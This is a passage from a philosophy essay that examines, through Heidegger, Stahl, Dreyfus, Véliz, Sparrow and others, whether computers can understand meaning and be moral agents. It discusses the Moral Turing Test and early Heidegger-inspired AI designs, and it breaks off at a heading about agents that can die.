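In *Heidegger and the Ground of Ethics* (1998), the American philosopher Frederick Olafson argues that Heidegger's sketch of being-with contains the ideas of trust and responsibility that are central to morality, although Heidegger never developed them. Heidegger does say that Dasein exists essentially "for the sake of Others".

The argument is roughly that people depend on one another to find out how things are, and that this dependence already involves obligations. For example, a driver who asks a farmer whether she can get through a ford relies on him to tell her how deep the water is, and he knows this. If he lies, he exploits the same reliance that allows them to talk about the ford at all.

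Heidegger counts being against one another as a way of being-with. The lying farmer is with the driver as fully as an honest one would be, so being-with alone cannot explain what is wrong with the lie. Heidegger claims only to describe what makes morality possible, and he adds that the same condition makes moral evil possible. Olafson can answer that lying depends on honesty, since nobody would believe the farmer if farmers usually lied. This is true, and it explains why lying could not become the general practice, but it doesn't explain why the farmer shouldn't lie just this once.

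Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who had studied with Heidegger in Freiburg, thought that ethics begins when people face each other. He rejected being-with as the starting point because it puts people side by side, occupied with the same thing, like two roofers on a roof. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argues that another person's face makes a claim on me before I have agreed to anything, and that the first thing it forbids is killing. *Nicolas de Warren*, a review of that philosopher's book *Original Forgiveness*, describes Levinas as replacing an "original freedom" with an "original responsibility" for the other person. Levinas thinks that if I could meet another person only as someone who has a place in my world, I would already have reduced her to something of mine.

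This is a little unfair to Heidegger, who denies that the other person is a duplicate of oneself. But Levinas is right that being-with does not imply that I owe the other person anything. His view also makes a shared world less important than it first seemed. A fisherman who finds a foreign sailor half drowned on the beach knows he must help, even if they share no language or customs. But Levinas's view does not make moral understanding much easier for a machine, because he ties giving to bodily need. He complains that Heidegger's Dasein is never hungry, and he later says that only someone who eats can give her bread away for another's sake. He describes the claim of the face rather than arguing for it, so a reader who does not recognise it from experience has no premise to dispute.

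### The Dreyfus brothers on ethical skill

In *What Is Morality?* (1990), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus give an argument that depends much less on Heidegger's ontology. They treat acting well as a skill that people acquire in five stages, much as they learn to drive.

A novice follows rules about features he can recognise without experience. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer shows a certain speed, and a child learns never to lie. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to notice things nobody defined for him, such as the sound of a straining engine or the look on the face of someone hurt by the truth. He adds exceptions to his rules and now thinks he should never lie unless the truth would seriously harm someone.

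Before long there are too many such things to attend to at once. A competent performer copes by choosing a plan and using it to decide what to look out for. Since he chose the plan himself rather than following a rule, he feels responsible for how it turns out, and he is pleased or sorry afterwards. The brothers think this involvement is what takes a learner further. They draw on Patricia Benner, who studied how nurses learn and thought that trainees who protected themselves by staying detached did not become experts.

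A proficient driver coming to a bend on a wet road feels that he is going too fast and then works out whether to brake, whereas an expert has already taken his foot off the accelerator. Similarly, an ethical expert tells the truth or lies, as the situation requires, without consulting a principle. In an unfamiliar situation she may stop to think, but she examines her intuition rather than replacing it with a theory. To show that experts can perform without calculating, the Dreyfus brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result is striking, but it concerns one man and a game with fixed rules.

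The step to a shared world requires two more premises. The first is that learners reach the higher stages only by practising and caring how things turn out. The second is that in ethics they have to practise among people who can thank them, complain and forgive. If both are true, a learner has to take part in ethical life to become an expert in it, and watching from close by is not enough. But the evidence for the first premise comes from human learners, so it doesn't show whether something that learned in a different way would also have to care.

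The comparison with driving is weakest when it comes to mistakes. A driver who takes a bend too fast will skid whatever his friends think, but a boy who learns to be hard on the servants in a household that admires hardness will only be encouraged. The brothers follow Aristotle in holding that what is best is evident only to the good person, but even if this is true, it doesn't help the boy find out who the good people are.

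It is also unclear whether their expert has moral understanding in Hills's sense, which includes being able to explain in one's own words why an action is wrong. An expert who just sees what to do may be unable to say why. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Bergamin, 2016) examines a long debate between Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell on a closely related issue. Dreyfus held that skilful action at its best involves no concepts, and in that respect is like an animal's. McDowell held that conceptual understanding is at work in everything a human being does, so that even unreflective human actions differ from similar actions by animals. Bergamin calls human skill "post-conceptual", meaning that people find their way around a world of concepts as directly as animals find their way around their surroundings. If he is right, an expert may act without deliberating and still be able to give her reasons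 afterwards.

### McDowell and the kind neighbour

McDowell had reached his own view of virtue much earlier, in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). His argument can be set out as follows.

1. A kind person can tell, reliably and in very different situations, what kindness requires. So she knows something.
2. If a set of rules could capture what she knows, somebody with no feeling for kindness could apply the rules mechanically and always get the same results.
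3. However carefully anyone drew up the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically would strike the kind person as wrong.
4. So no set of rules captures what she knows.
5. In general, what keeps people going on in the same way, even with a rule like "add 2", is that they share a sense of what is similar to what, what matters, what is outrageous and what is funny.
6. So her knowledge can be real knowledge even though nothing stands behind it except responses that she shares with others.

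Suppose a man brings soup to a neighbour who has just lost her husband. He might follow the rule that one should keep the bereaved company, but she may be longing for everyone to go home. A better rule would be to ask her what she wants, but she may be too tired to want anything and feel she has to reassure him. A kind man sees from the way she stands at the door that he should leave the soup and go. He could say afterwards what he noticed, but if he turned it into a rule, it would fail with some other grieving person.

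The third premise is plausible, as anyone who has tried to write rules for a school or a hospital will probably agree. McDowell supports it mainly by appeal to what a thoughtful person would expect, which is not a proof. It also applies to fewer machines than it may seem to. It counts against trying to program kindness as a list of rules, but a system that learned from examples would not contain such a list. The argument would not apply to that system unless there were some other reason to think it could not pick up the neighbour's sense of what matters.

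McDowell's reason would be that people acquire this sense through upbringing. In *Mind and World* (1994), he calls the result "second nature" and says that a child acquires it above all by learning a language, in which a tradition has stored its ideas about what is a reason for what. His account may not require a learner to live the practice, although the emphasis on upbringing suggests that it does. Language is the main way into the practice, and McDowell does not argue that someone who learned the language other than through childhood would miss what is stored there.

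### Thick concepts

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams calls concepts "thick" if they describe and evaluate at once, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "ought". Whether "coward", "brutal" or "cruel" applies to somebody depends on what the world is like, and when one of them does apply, it usually gives people a reason to do something.

Cruel actions are hard to identify in neutral terms. A dentist may cause more pain than a bully. A grandmother who brings presents for all the children except one causes no physical pain, and a boy who pulls the legs off a fly may cause none either. A man who makes his dog wait for its dinner is training it or being cruel to it, depending on his reason and how long the dog waits. Someone who knew only the neutral facts would have trouble seeing what the cruel cases have in common, and more trouble predicting which new cases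 would be cruel. Williams concludes that someone can use a concept like cruelty only if they grasp the evaluative point of view from which these cases belong together.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept combines a description with an attitude, and that anyone can learn the description without adopting the attitude. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith added a more general argument. People learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, so the cases must share some pattern, or nobody could learn the words. If there is a pattern, they argued, something without our attitudes could learn to recognize it.

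I̶t̶

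## The argument that computers lack what moral agents need

McDowell, Williams and Levinas wrote about people, whereas Stahl applies the idea of a shared practice to computers. He starts from information rather than from virtue or the face of another person. Stahl thinks it would be a mistake to expect computers to be good at moral decisions because such decisions require information and computers are called information processors. In his view, that expectation misunderstands what information is.

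### From data to moral judgement

Stahl presents his argument over several sections of his paper. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. An agent needs information about a situation to judge what is right in it.
2. Information is data with meaning.
3. Data get their meaning from a practice that people share, as words get theirs from their use in a language.
4. Only those who take part in the practice can grasp this meaning.
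5. Computers take no part in it.
6. So computers process data, not information.
7. So computers cannot judge what is right, and they are not moral agents.

Stahl defines information as data with meaning, a definition he takes from the textbooks of his own discipline, information systems. A thermometer reading of 39.4 is data, and to a nurse it means that the patient has a fever. Stahl admits that this definition leaves "meaning" to be explained. He also argues that there are no data until someone selects them, because every situation has endlessly many aspects. This is easier to see with social objects, since a crown or an altar is of use only to people who know what it means.

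An engineer might object that the thermometer's signal is already information in the technical sense, which ignores meaning. Stahl could accept this usage and say instead that moral judgement requires a grasp of what the data mean. This would change little in his argument, which depends on his claims about practice.

Stahl starts by assuming cognitivism, the view that moral statements can be true or false. This assumption favours the machine, because if moral questions can have correct answers, a machine might find them by applying the right theory to the right facts. Some opponents of cognitivism hold that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, much as booing does. On their view, a machine without attitudes would be ruled out as a moral agent however it handled information. Stahl also mentions ways computers might do better than people. A utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever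 produces the most good overall, could use their speed to add up benefits and harms. A Kantian has to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, which is partly a matter of logic, and a machine without emotions would not favour anyone.

Stahl is less generous at the heart of his argument, where he writes that the moral quality of an action depends on no objective criteria and is "a social construction". A cognitivist who thinks slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it would reject this. Stahl can still call himself a cognitivist because he accepts, as Habermas does, truths that people establish together in discussion. But this makes shared practice part of what morality is, and a reader who doubts that machines need to share a practice has no reason to accept that. His main example is more persuasive because it works for almost any theory of right and wrong.

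### An old lady on the pavement

A man pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. From this alone, nobody can say whether he did wrong. Stahl mentions a number of further facts that would matter, and it is easy to see how they could change the verdict:

- A reckless skater was about to run into her, so the push was a rescue.
- A lorry was coming and the man wanted her dead, so it was attempted murder or worse.
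- She had asked him to push her, which makes it odd but probably not an assault.
- A bird flew past and startled him, so it was an accident.
- He had taken drugs that clouded his judgement, and the blame may belong to his decision to take them.

It also matters, at least to a utilitarian, whether she got across the street safely.

The list has no natural end, because almost anything can become relevant given something else. The colour of her coat would normally be irrelevant, but it would matter if the man knew that a gunman was looking for a woman in red. A programmer therefore could not prepare a machine for every case by listing the relevant features. Adding a rule about when coats matter would handle this case but leave the same problem in the next. AI researchers met a closely related difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to program robots. Stahl concludes that no algorithm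 can decide in advance which data are relevant. People can, he says, because they are in the situation and create what is relevant in it by interacting.

However, people have no method for deciding in advance what matters either. They work it out as they go along and sometimes get it wrong, so a fair comparison would test whether a machine can do the same. If "algorithm" means a fixed list of relevant features, Stahl is right, but his argument then has the same limit as McDowell's about kindness and doesn't apply to machines that learn from examples. If it means any procedure a computer could carry out, including one learned through training, his example doesn't show that no such algorithm exists. Stahl's conclusion is closer to the first, narrower claim. He says that programming meaning into a machine from the top down is not feasible because situations are too complex.

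The example also confuses a lack of information with a lack of understanding. A machine that saw the push through a street camera might condemn the man because the skater was out of shot. A human judge with the same footage would probably condemn him too, and we would not conclude that the judge didn't understand what pushing means. To show that the machine lacked understanding, we would have to give it the whole story and find that it still could not tell that the skater mattered and the pigeons on the roof opposite did not.

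### The Moral Turing Test

Stahl expects critics to ask what meaning is and how he knows that computers lack it. To avoid an endless dispute, he turns to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). Allen, a philosopher of mind, had worked mostly on animal cognition. In an interview with the Austrian defence ministry (BMLV, 2010), he recalled that he had asked Varner, an ethicist, to co-write the article and had begun with the technical question of whether a machine could compute ethical theories like Kant's or Bentham's.

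Philosophers disagree about ethical standards, so Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a test of moral agency that did not depend on agreement about those standards. In Alan Turing's original test, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality, and a machine counts as a moral agent if questioners identify it no more often than they would by chance.

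The three philosophers saw that this measures talk rather than action, so they considered a version in which the questioner reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed. But a machine might then give itself away by behaving better than a person would. In their comparative test, the questioner therefore says whether one of the two acted less morally than the other, and the machine passes if it does not come out worse. Being too good is also a problem in the conversational test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that people rated a language model's moral evaluations above human ones and could still tell the two apart.

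The comparative test avoids this problem, but it requires the questioners to apply their own ethical standards, so it loses the neutrality that made the idea attractive. It also lets a machine pass by being no worse than a rather bad person. Philosophers disagree about whether any version is worth having. Bohn (2024) defends the idea in *The Moral Turing Test*, while Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that such tests examine how well an agent converses, not how it acts. The comparative version partly answers their objection.

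Stahl thought that machines would fail for some time. Suppose a questioner asks whether the man who pushed the old lady owes her an apology, given that a bird had startled him. Stahl thought that to discuss this competently, a machine would have to know about the inner states of moral agents, how people come to hold each other responsible, and the morality that their society accepts. It could know these things only by understanding the whole situation. He appealed to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and inferred that a machine could understand a language only by being part of its use and development. He could not see how computers would do that.

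Stahl argues that passing the test requires understanding, and that understanding requires taking part in the practice. If a machine passed, we could conclude that it understood, and that it either had taken part or hadn't needed to. Or we could dismiss the pass as imitation, but then passing would be no evidence of understanding, and Stahl's argument requires a test of understanding. Stahl doesn't choose between these conclusions. He says that a machine that passed would be a moral agent by the standard of the test, but he ends the paper by saying that it would take another debate to clarify what passing meant for its moral status.

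Beavers (2011) worries more generally that if a machine can pass the test without conscience or intentions, an inner life may be enough for moral agency but is no longer necessary. He thinks this leads to a kind of nihilism, because it removes the inner sanctions and accountability on which ethics has traditionally depended. Stahl himself sees no good reason to think that a computer able to pass Turing's original test would fail the moral one. Oddly, this means his argument is about understanding language in general, and morality adds no obstacle of its own.

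### How anyone gets into the practice

People must understand what others mean to take part in moral discussion, but according to Stahl they can only understand this by taking part. If both claims were strictly true, no child could learn to talk about right and wrong. Stahl notices this circularity and answers that human beings grow into the role of moral agents through socialisation, enculturation and learning.

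He doesn't explain how growing up solves the problem, but an example can show how. A two-year-old who has hit her brother says "sorry" because her father tells her to. She has little idea what it means, but her brother stops crying, and her father treats her as having apologised. After some years of this, she means it when she says it. The circle is harmless because taking part and understanding both come in degrees, so a learner can begin with very little of either. A machine might begin in the same way if people treated its first clumsy remarks as contributions.

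Stahl then asks what a computer would need to go through a similar development, and he draws on Heidegger mainly in this part of the argument. He says it would need a shared life-world and, to take part in one, a body, emotions and equal standing. It would also need to be able to learn, which he calls the most important cognitive capacity. With a body and the ability to learn, an agent could respond to its surroundings and grow into a context of meaning.

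Stahl's argument supports the requirement of taking part much better than the requirement of having a body. Wittgenstein's remark about use gives him a reason to think that meaning depends on participation. For embodiment, he mainly observes that AI research was moving towards robots that interact with their surroundings, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks. But a trend in engineering doesn't establish that understanding requires a body. People can argue about a moral question by letter for years without knowing anything about each other's bodies. This doesn't prove that a body is unnecessary, since the letter writers have bodies and learned to speak with them. But it does show that the two requirements are different, and Stahl gives no argument that leads from one to the other.

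The case for requiring emotions is just as thin. Stahl earlier suggests that lacking emotions might be an advantage for a Kantian machine, and he never explains why it would need them to learn what words mean. Heidegger's account of mood, on which nothing can be threatening to a pure observer, could supply a reason, but Stahl does not use it.

Equal standing cannot be a condition for acquiring a life-world, at least in any ordinary sense of "equal", because children acquire theirs from adults who care for and correct them. Equality makes more sense as a condition of full participation later on, when a speaker can challenge others and has to answer their challenges. On that reading it is the most defensible of the three requirements, because two parties can hardly have a discussion if one never has to answer for anything.

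Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases his whole argument on this last point and does not rely on machines' lack of a body. He holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, and that a speaker can lose standing if the challenge succeeds. Language models produce sentences, but only people decide whether they are correct and bear the consequences of relying on them. In his view, giving the model a robot body would not change this.

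Fenoglio and Stahl differ about whether better technology could help. Stahl says that his argument "is not a fundamental one" and applies to the current state of computing. An argument of principle would require showing that computers will never understand meaning, which he thinks would be quite difficult. Citing his paper as proof that machines can never be moral agents is therefore a misreading. His premise that computers take no part in the practice was a judgement about the machines of 2004, and it needs to be checked again for machines that converse with people all day.

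Fenoglio, by contrast, calls the asymmetry structural and says it holds however capable models become. On his view, no behaviour could show that a machine had overcome it, because it concerns the position a speaker occupies among others. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. Making the asymmetry independent of behaviour protects his view from contrary test results, but it also makes the view less relevant to understanding. A retired judge no longer has the standing to decide a case, but she may still understand it better than anyone in the courtroom. If she can understand the case without that standing, Fenoglio would need a further argument to show that a machine without standing understands nothing.

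### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reach the opposite conclusion to Stahl in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it, meaning which of its observable features we take into account. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). They count an agent as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind.

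A machine that hands out tablets in a nursing home might respond to residents' requests, give reminders at noon without being asked, and learn to remind one man later because he sleeps in. If it gives him a double dose, it has caused harm, and at the nurses' level of description it is a moral agent. An engineer who can read the program may see only a fixed set of instructions, including those for adjusting the reminders. At her level the machine doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders would judge the machine by whether its actions stay within a threshold that people have set, such as a maximum error in the dose.

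They separate accountability from responsibility. The machine is accountable because it is the source of the harm, but it isn't responsible, since responsibility would require the right intentions. People can still respond to the machine by modifying it or taking it out of service.

Critics have objected to nearly every part of this. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticizes the three criteria, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that a machine is not a moral agent if its designer can see that a table it cannot modify controls everything it does. In that case, the paper argues, the designer bears full responsibility. This second objection is stronger as a point about responsibility than about agency. A neuroscientist who described a nurse cell by cell would not find an agent at that level either, but we still consider the nurse an agent. The important difference is that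 nobody designed the nurse, so she has no designer to hold responsible.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects the separation of accountability from responsibility. She argues that to identify someone as a moral agent is to treat her as a proper target for praise and blame. She adds that tornadoes can also act without human help. The comparison is flawed, because a tornado does not learn from its encounters and so fails the test of adaptability. But she is right that "moral agent" usually means more than something that can learn and cause good or harm.

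Floridi and Sanders disagree with Stahl less than it seems. On their account, a moral agent need not understand anything, so Stahl could accept everything they say about the tablet machine and still hold that it does not understand why an overdose is bad. They do show that people can judge and correct machines without first finding out whether the machines understand.

Stahl took up this idea himself in a later paper, *Responsible computers?* (2006), proposing that people hold computers "quasi-responsible". He argues that people hold one another responsible mainly to bring about a better state of affairs through rewards and punishments. The usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom, intention and emotion, apply because the threat of punishment wouldn't work without them. Computers do not meet these conditions, but if attaching sanctions to a computer has good results,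 people can do so without claiming that it is a person.

Stahl's example is the planning software of a large multinational company. The software took vast amounts of labour to build and can adapt. People may lose their jobs because of its decisions, yet one can rarely trace a particular decision to a particular programmer. People could blame the system itself, make it financially liable, or "sentence it to death" by outlawing its use. Stahl admits that the effects would ultimately fall on people such as managers, shareholders and users. He thinks holding the system responsible is still worthwhile where it is unclear who is to blame, but insists that this must not become a general excuse for people.

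Véliz fears that this would happen if people treated algorithms as moral agents, because those who build and use them would have less reason to be careful. Sparrow et al. (2025) write in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics who have considered the matter think a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. Quasi-responsibility is compatible with that view, as long as a court that bans the software also asks who installed it. But quasi-responsibility does not make the software any more of a moral agent in the sense of Stahl's earlier paper, and in 2006 he still says that computers cannot really understand human beings.

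### Caring, authority and pain

Other philosophers think that machines lack something more basic than membership of a practice. John Haugeland, who wrote extensively on Heidegger, said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he retells a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. The farmer later offers to make peace, but the snake refuses because neither of them will ever forget what he has lost. Haugeland thinks that a reader who follows this story draws on a sense of what it is to lose something irreplaceable. In his view, only a being that cares about who it is and about its life as a whole has this sense, and computers do not care about anything.

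The fable shows how much of ordinary language is about things that matter to people. But readers may be able to follow it without caring about their own lives, if they know a good deal about how other people care about theirs. Language models can now explain why the snake refuses. Haugeland's defenders can reply that the explanation means nothing to the model, but they must then say what the reader grasps that the explanation leaves out.

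The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more concerned with what gives moral words their weight. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles are sensible but finds something shallow about Adam.

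Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by saying that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sums for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision, and any remorse will be Adam's. Advice can still help Adam, but its weight depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father may have something to say to him, while the same sentence printed on a tea towel would be banal. Sparrow argues that machines have no lives that could give their words this weight, and that they lack faces and bodies expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from pretence. He thinks we could justifiably credit them with remorse only if their expressions and their place alongside us in daily life gave them the moral reality that other people have for us. He struggles to imagine this, and suspects it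 would then be unclear whether they were still machines.

Unlike Stahl, Sparrow gives an argument for requiring a body. Sparrow thinks a body lets others see that an agent is sorry, whereas Stahl thought it would help the agent learn what things mean. But people can recognise remorse in a letter, although usually when they already know the writer's kind of life.

Adam's mistake also doesn't show that the app understands nothing, because he would be just as shallow if he handed the decision to the wisest woman in the hospital and slept soundly afterwards. Moral authority is different from moral understanding. A young doctor who has never lost anybody may see clearly what Adam should consider and be able to explain why, yet Adam may still be right to listen more closely to the woman who lost her father. If so, a machine might have the abilities on Hills's list but no moral authority.

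Véliz's own argument depends on sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines moral zombies, creatures that give to charity, break promises and apologise exactly as we do but feel nothing. She argues that these zombies are not moral agents, and that algorithms behave like them in some ways.

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to value something.
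2. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

A robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. According to Véliz, the stranger's aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot. They are not a reason for it to help, because it has no desires and no idea what an aching arm feels like. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since she allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks anything able to identify and solve moral problems would have to be sentient, so she denies that there could be any of Moor's explicit ethical agents, which do this without being conscious.

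She accepts that her view of motivation comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. This is a reason to think that an unfeeling machine would not care about doing right, but a weaker reason to think that it could not know what is right, since people sometimes know what is right and are not moved to do it. For understanding, she relies on the separate claim that one must have felt pain to know what it means to inflict it. This is plausible for cruelty, but many wrongs involve no pain. If the care robot told the daughter about the cancer and her mother never found out, the robot would have betrayed the mother without causing her any pain.

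Véliz also says that people can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it. That fairly describes a chess program or ad-targeting software, but a language model often changes its answer when a user points out something it had overlooked. She could reply that the user's remark is just another instruction, but a critic could then ask why the same remark counts as more than an instruction when it changes a person's mind.

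Of these three arguments, only Haugeland's owes much to Heidegger. Its central idea, that understanding belongs to a being whose own life is at issue for it, is close to Heidegger's definition of Dasein. Sparrow draws on Gaita and Wittgenstein. His condition for attributing remorse to machines requires something like a shared world, but he reaches it without Heidegger's account of existence. Véliz's argument requires neither a shared world nor that account. She treats sentience as necessary for moral agency but does not claim that it is enough. A sentient machine that had grown up alone on an island would meet her condition, but it would still lack the upbringing among others that Stahl thinks moral agents need.

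## Machines built on Heidegger's ideas

Stahl saw no reason in principle why a computer could never share a life-world, so one way to test his claim is to try to build a machine that has a world. Researchers have attempted this since the 1980s, some using Heidegger's ideas. Their failures are weak evidence that machines cannot have a world, since a design may fail for many reasons.

### Frames for choosing frames

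In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught a course on Heidegger at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students from the AI laboratory told him that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. Dreyfus recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that when he examined early AI research, he found it relied on old philosophical ideas, such as Descartes' view that the mind works with inner representations. Marvin Minsky, who headed the laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus recognised this as the view Heidegger had attacked, that people add values to neutral things, and objected that a stored function is only one more fact.

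Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was the relevance problem, which is how to pick out, from indefinitely many facts, those that matter in the present situation. The frame problem is one version of it. When something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold. A robot that carries a tray of cups into the next room must record that the cups have moved too, but the colour of the walls and its owner's birthday are the same as before. The robot cannot check every stored fact in time, but to check only the relevant ones it must already have a way to identify them.

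Minsky suggested that programmers describe typical situations in structures called frames. A frame lists the features that normally matter and gives default values for those the program has not observed. A birthday-party frame might include a cake, guests and presents, so when a guest arrives with a parcel, the program assumes it is a present.

Dreyfus replied that the program is not at the party, and that before it can use the frame, it has to recognise the situation as a birthday party and not a bakery or a play rehearsal. To do so, it must identify which of the available facts are signs of a party. If it uses another frame to identify them, it needs a way to choose that frame too, and so on without end.

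The regress resembles Wittgenstein's regress of rules and has the same limit. It shows that something other than a frame has to select the frames, but a mechanism that learned to tell parties from bakeries by seeing many of each could do this. The programs of the time had no such mechanism, so the regress was a serious problem for them. According to Dreyfus, researchers avoided it by confining their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which the programmer had decided beforehand what could be relevant, and nobody managed to extend these to everyday life.

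Dreyfus's favourite example is a bet on a horse race. Bettors usually consider the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor who learns such a fact can see that it matters, even though bettors don't usually consider it. Dreyfus admits that this ability seems magical, because anything can be relevant to anything else. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the theory that thinking is computation, conceded in 1983 that nobody had a computational method for bringing all of a person's beliefs to bear on one question.

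### Ants, penguins and rabbits

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist whom Stahl cites, proposed in 1986 building robots without a stored description of the world. His robots continually read their sensors instead, on the principle that the best model of the world is the world itself. If somebody moves a chair, the robot's sensor readings change and it steers around the chair in its new place, with no stored map to go out of date.

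Dreyfus calls Brooks's approach an important advance but says that it sidestepped the frame problem. The robots responded only to a few fixed features that their sensors could detect, much as ants do, and did not learn. Such a robot always treats a chair as an obstacle, even when the chair is holding a fire door open. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later planned a humanoid robot, Cog, that would speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that progress had only been slower than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students, but Dreyfus suggests that the project may not have been progressing towards its goals at all.

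Philip Agre and David Chapman drew inspiration directly from Heidegger, after Dreyfus gave a talk at the laboratory. Their program, Pengi, played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations. Grammarians call words like "this" and "here" deictic because what they refer to depends on who uses them and where. A deictic representation stands for a role, such as *the block I could kick now*, whereas a conventional program would have given every block a name and a position. Different blocks fill the role at different moments, and the program treats whichever block fills it in the same way. When that block is close enough, a rule makes the player kick it. The program can ignore blocks that have no role in what it is doing.

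Agre compared these roles with Heidegger's ready-to-hand, the way things show up in use, and Dreyfus thinks Agre understood the idea better than he himself did at the time. Dreyfus had taken the ready-to-hand to be a class of objects, namely equipment, whereas Agre saw that it concerns how a situation prompts someone to act. Dreyfus still considers Pengi a dead end. Agre had fixed the possible roles and the responses to them in advance, so the program never had to discover that something new was relevant, and it learned nothing from playing. We can add that Pengi had a counterpart to the hammer's being *for hammering* but none to the shelter that makes the hammering worthwhile, since winning made no difference to it.

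Dreyfus was most hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds something to eat. Neurons in its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smell, strengthen their connections when they are active together, and the change reflects how well the food satisfied the rabbit's need. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb bursts into chaotic activity and then settles into a characteristic pattern, which Freeman calls an attractor. The bulb tends towards this pattern as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, wherever on the side it starts.

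In Freeman's view, the pattern reflects what carrots have meant to this rabbit and does not represent a carrot, so the rabbit does not first identify an object and then work out that it is food. Whenever the rabbit learns a new smell, all its other patterns shift slightly, whereas saving a new file on a computer leaves the old files unchanged. If Freeman is right, the rabbit does not need to search stored facts for the relevant ones, because its past successes and failures have already shaped how it responds.

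Freeman had programmed a version of his model, and Dreyfus thought it might be a step towards a genuinely Heideggerian AI. He also thought the model made even the racing bet less mysterious. That seems hasty, because a rabbit learns that a smell means food by repeatedly finding food, but a bettor can see the importance of the jockey's quarrel without ever having lost money on one. Dreyfus also says in a note that he is leaving aside the meaning that belongs only to human beings, who take a stand on what their own existence is, so he discusses only the significance that people share with animals. If Heidegger is right about people, moral understanding depends on the meaning that Dreyfus left aside.

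### A body very much like ours

Dreyfus ends his paper by raising a difficulty for Freeman's approach. Significance depends on the creature, so a flight of stairs is a way up for an adult and a danger to a baby. A machine would find things significant as we do only if its program included a model of "a body very much like ours", with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Dreyfus thought no one had any chance of building such a model.

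His argument assumes that a machine would have to learn what matters as the rabbit does, by having its own needs satisfied or frustrated. Later systems such as language models learn differently. A language model contains no hand-written frames. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it predicts text better. In the usual design, the model also calculates how strongly each earlier word should influence its next prediction. The word "goldenrod" may have little influence in a list of garden plants and a great deal in a story about a racehorse that has started to sneeze, and the programmers do not have to foresee either case.

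Current models can explain why a horse's allergy or a jockey's quarrel might affect a race, so Dreyfus's racing bet is no longer a good example of something computers cannot do. He was right that researchers would not get common sense by writing down facts and frames, but his claim that the alternative needs a model of the human body now looks doubtful.

One could reply that whoever described the race to the model had already picked out the goldenrod as worth mentioning. At the racecourse, a machine would have to notice some yellow flowers and connect them with the horse. That is harder, and success with written descriptions does not show that a machine could do it. One could also reply that people with bodies wrote the training texts, so the model depends on human bodies indirectly. This is true, but it is a much weaker requirement than the one Dreyfus stated. The sociologist Harry Collins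 had already argued against him that an individual with very little body can learn a great deal through language.

A model could identify everything that matters to a bettor at a race and still not care about the race itself. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) treats this lack of care as the fundamental deficit of machines. Like Heidegger, it traces care to people's awareness of death, so on this view a larger model would be no closer to caring about anything. Some researchers have responded by asking what would happen if artificial agents could die.

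### Agents that can die

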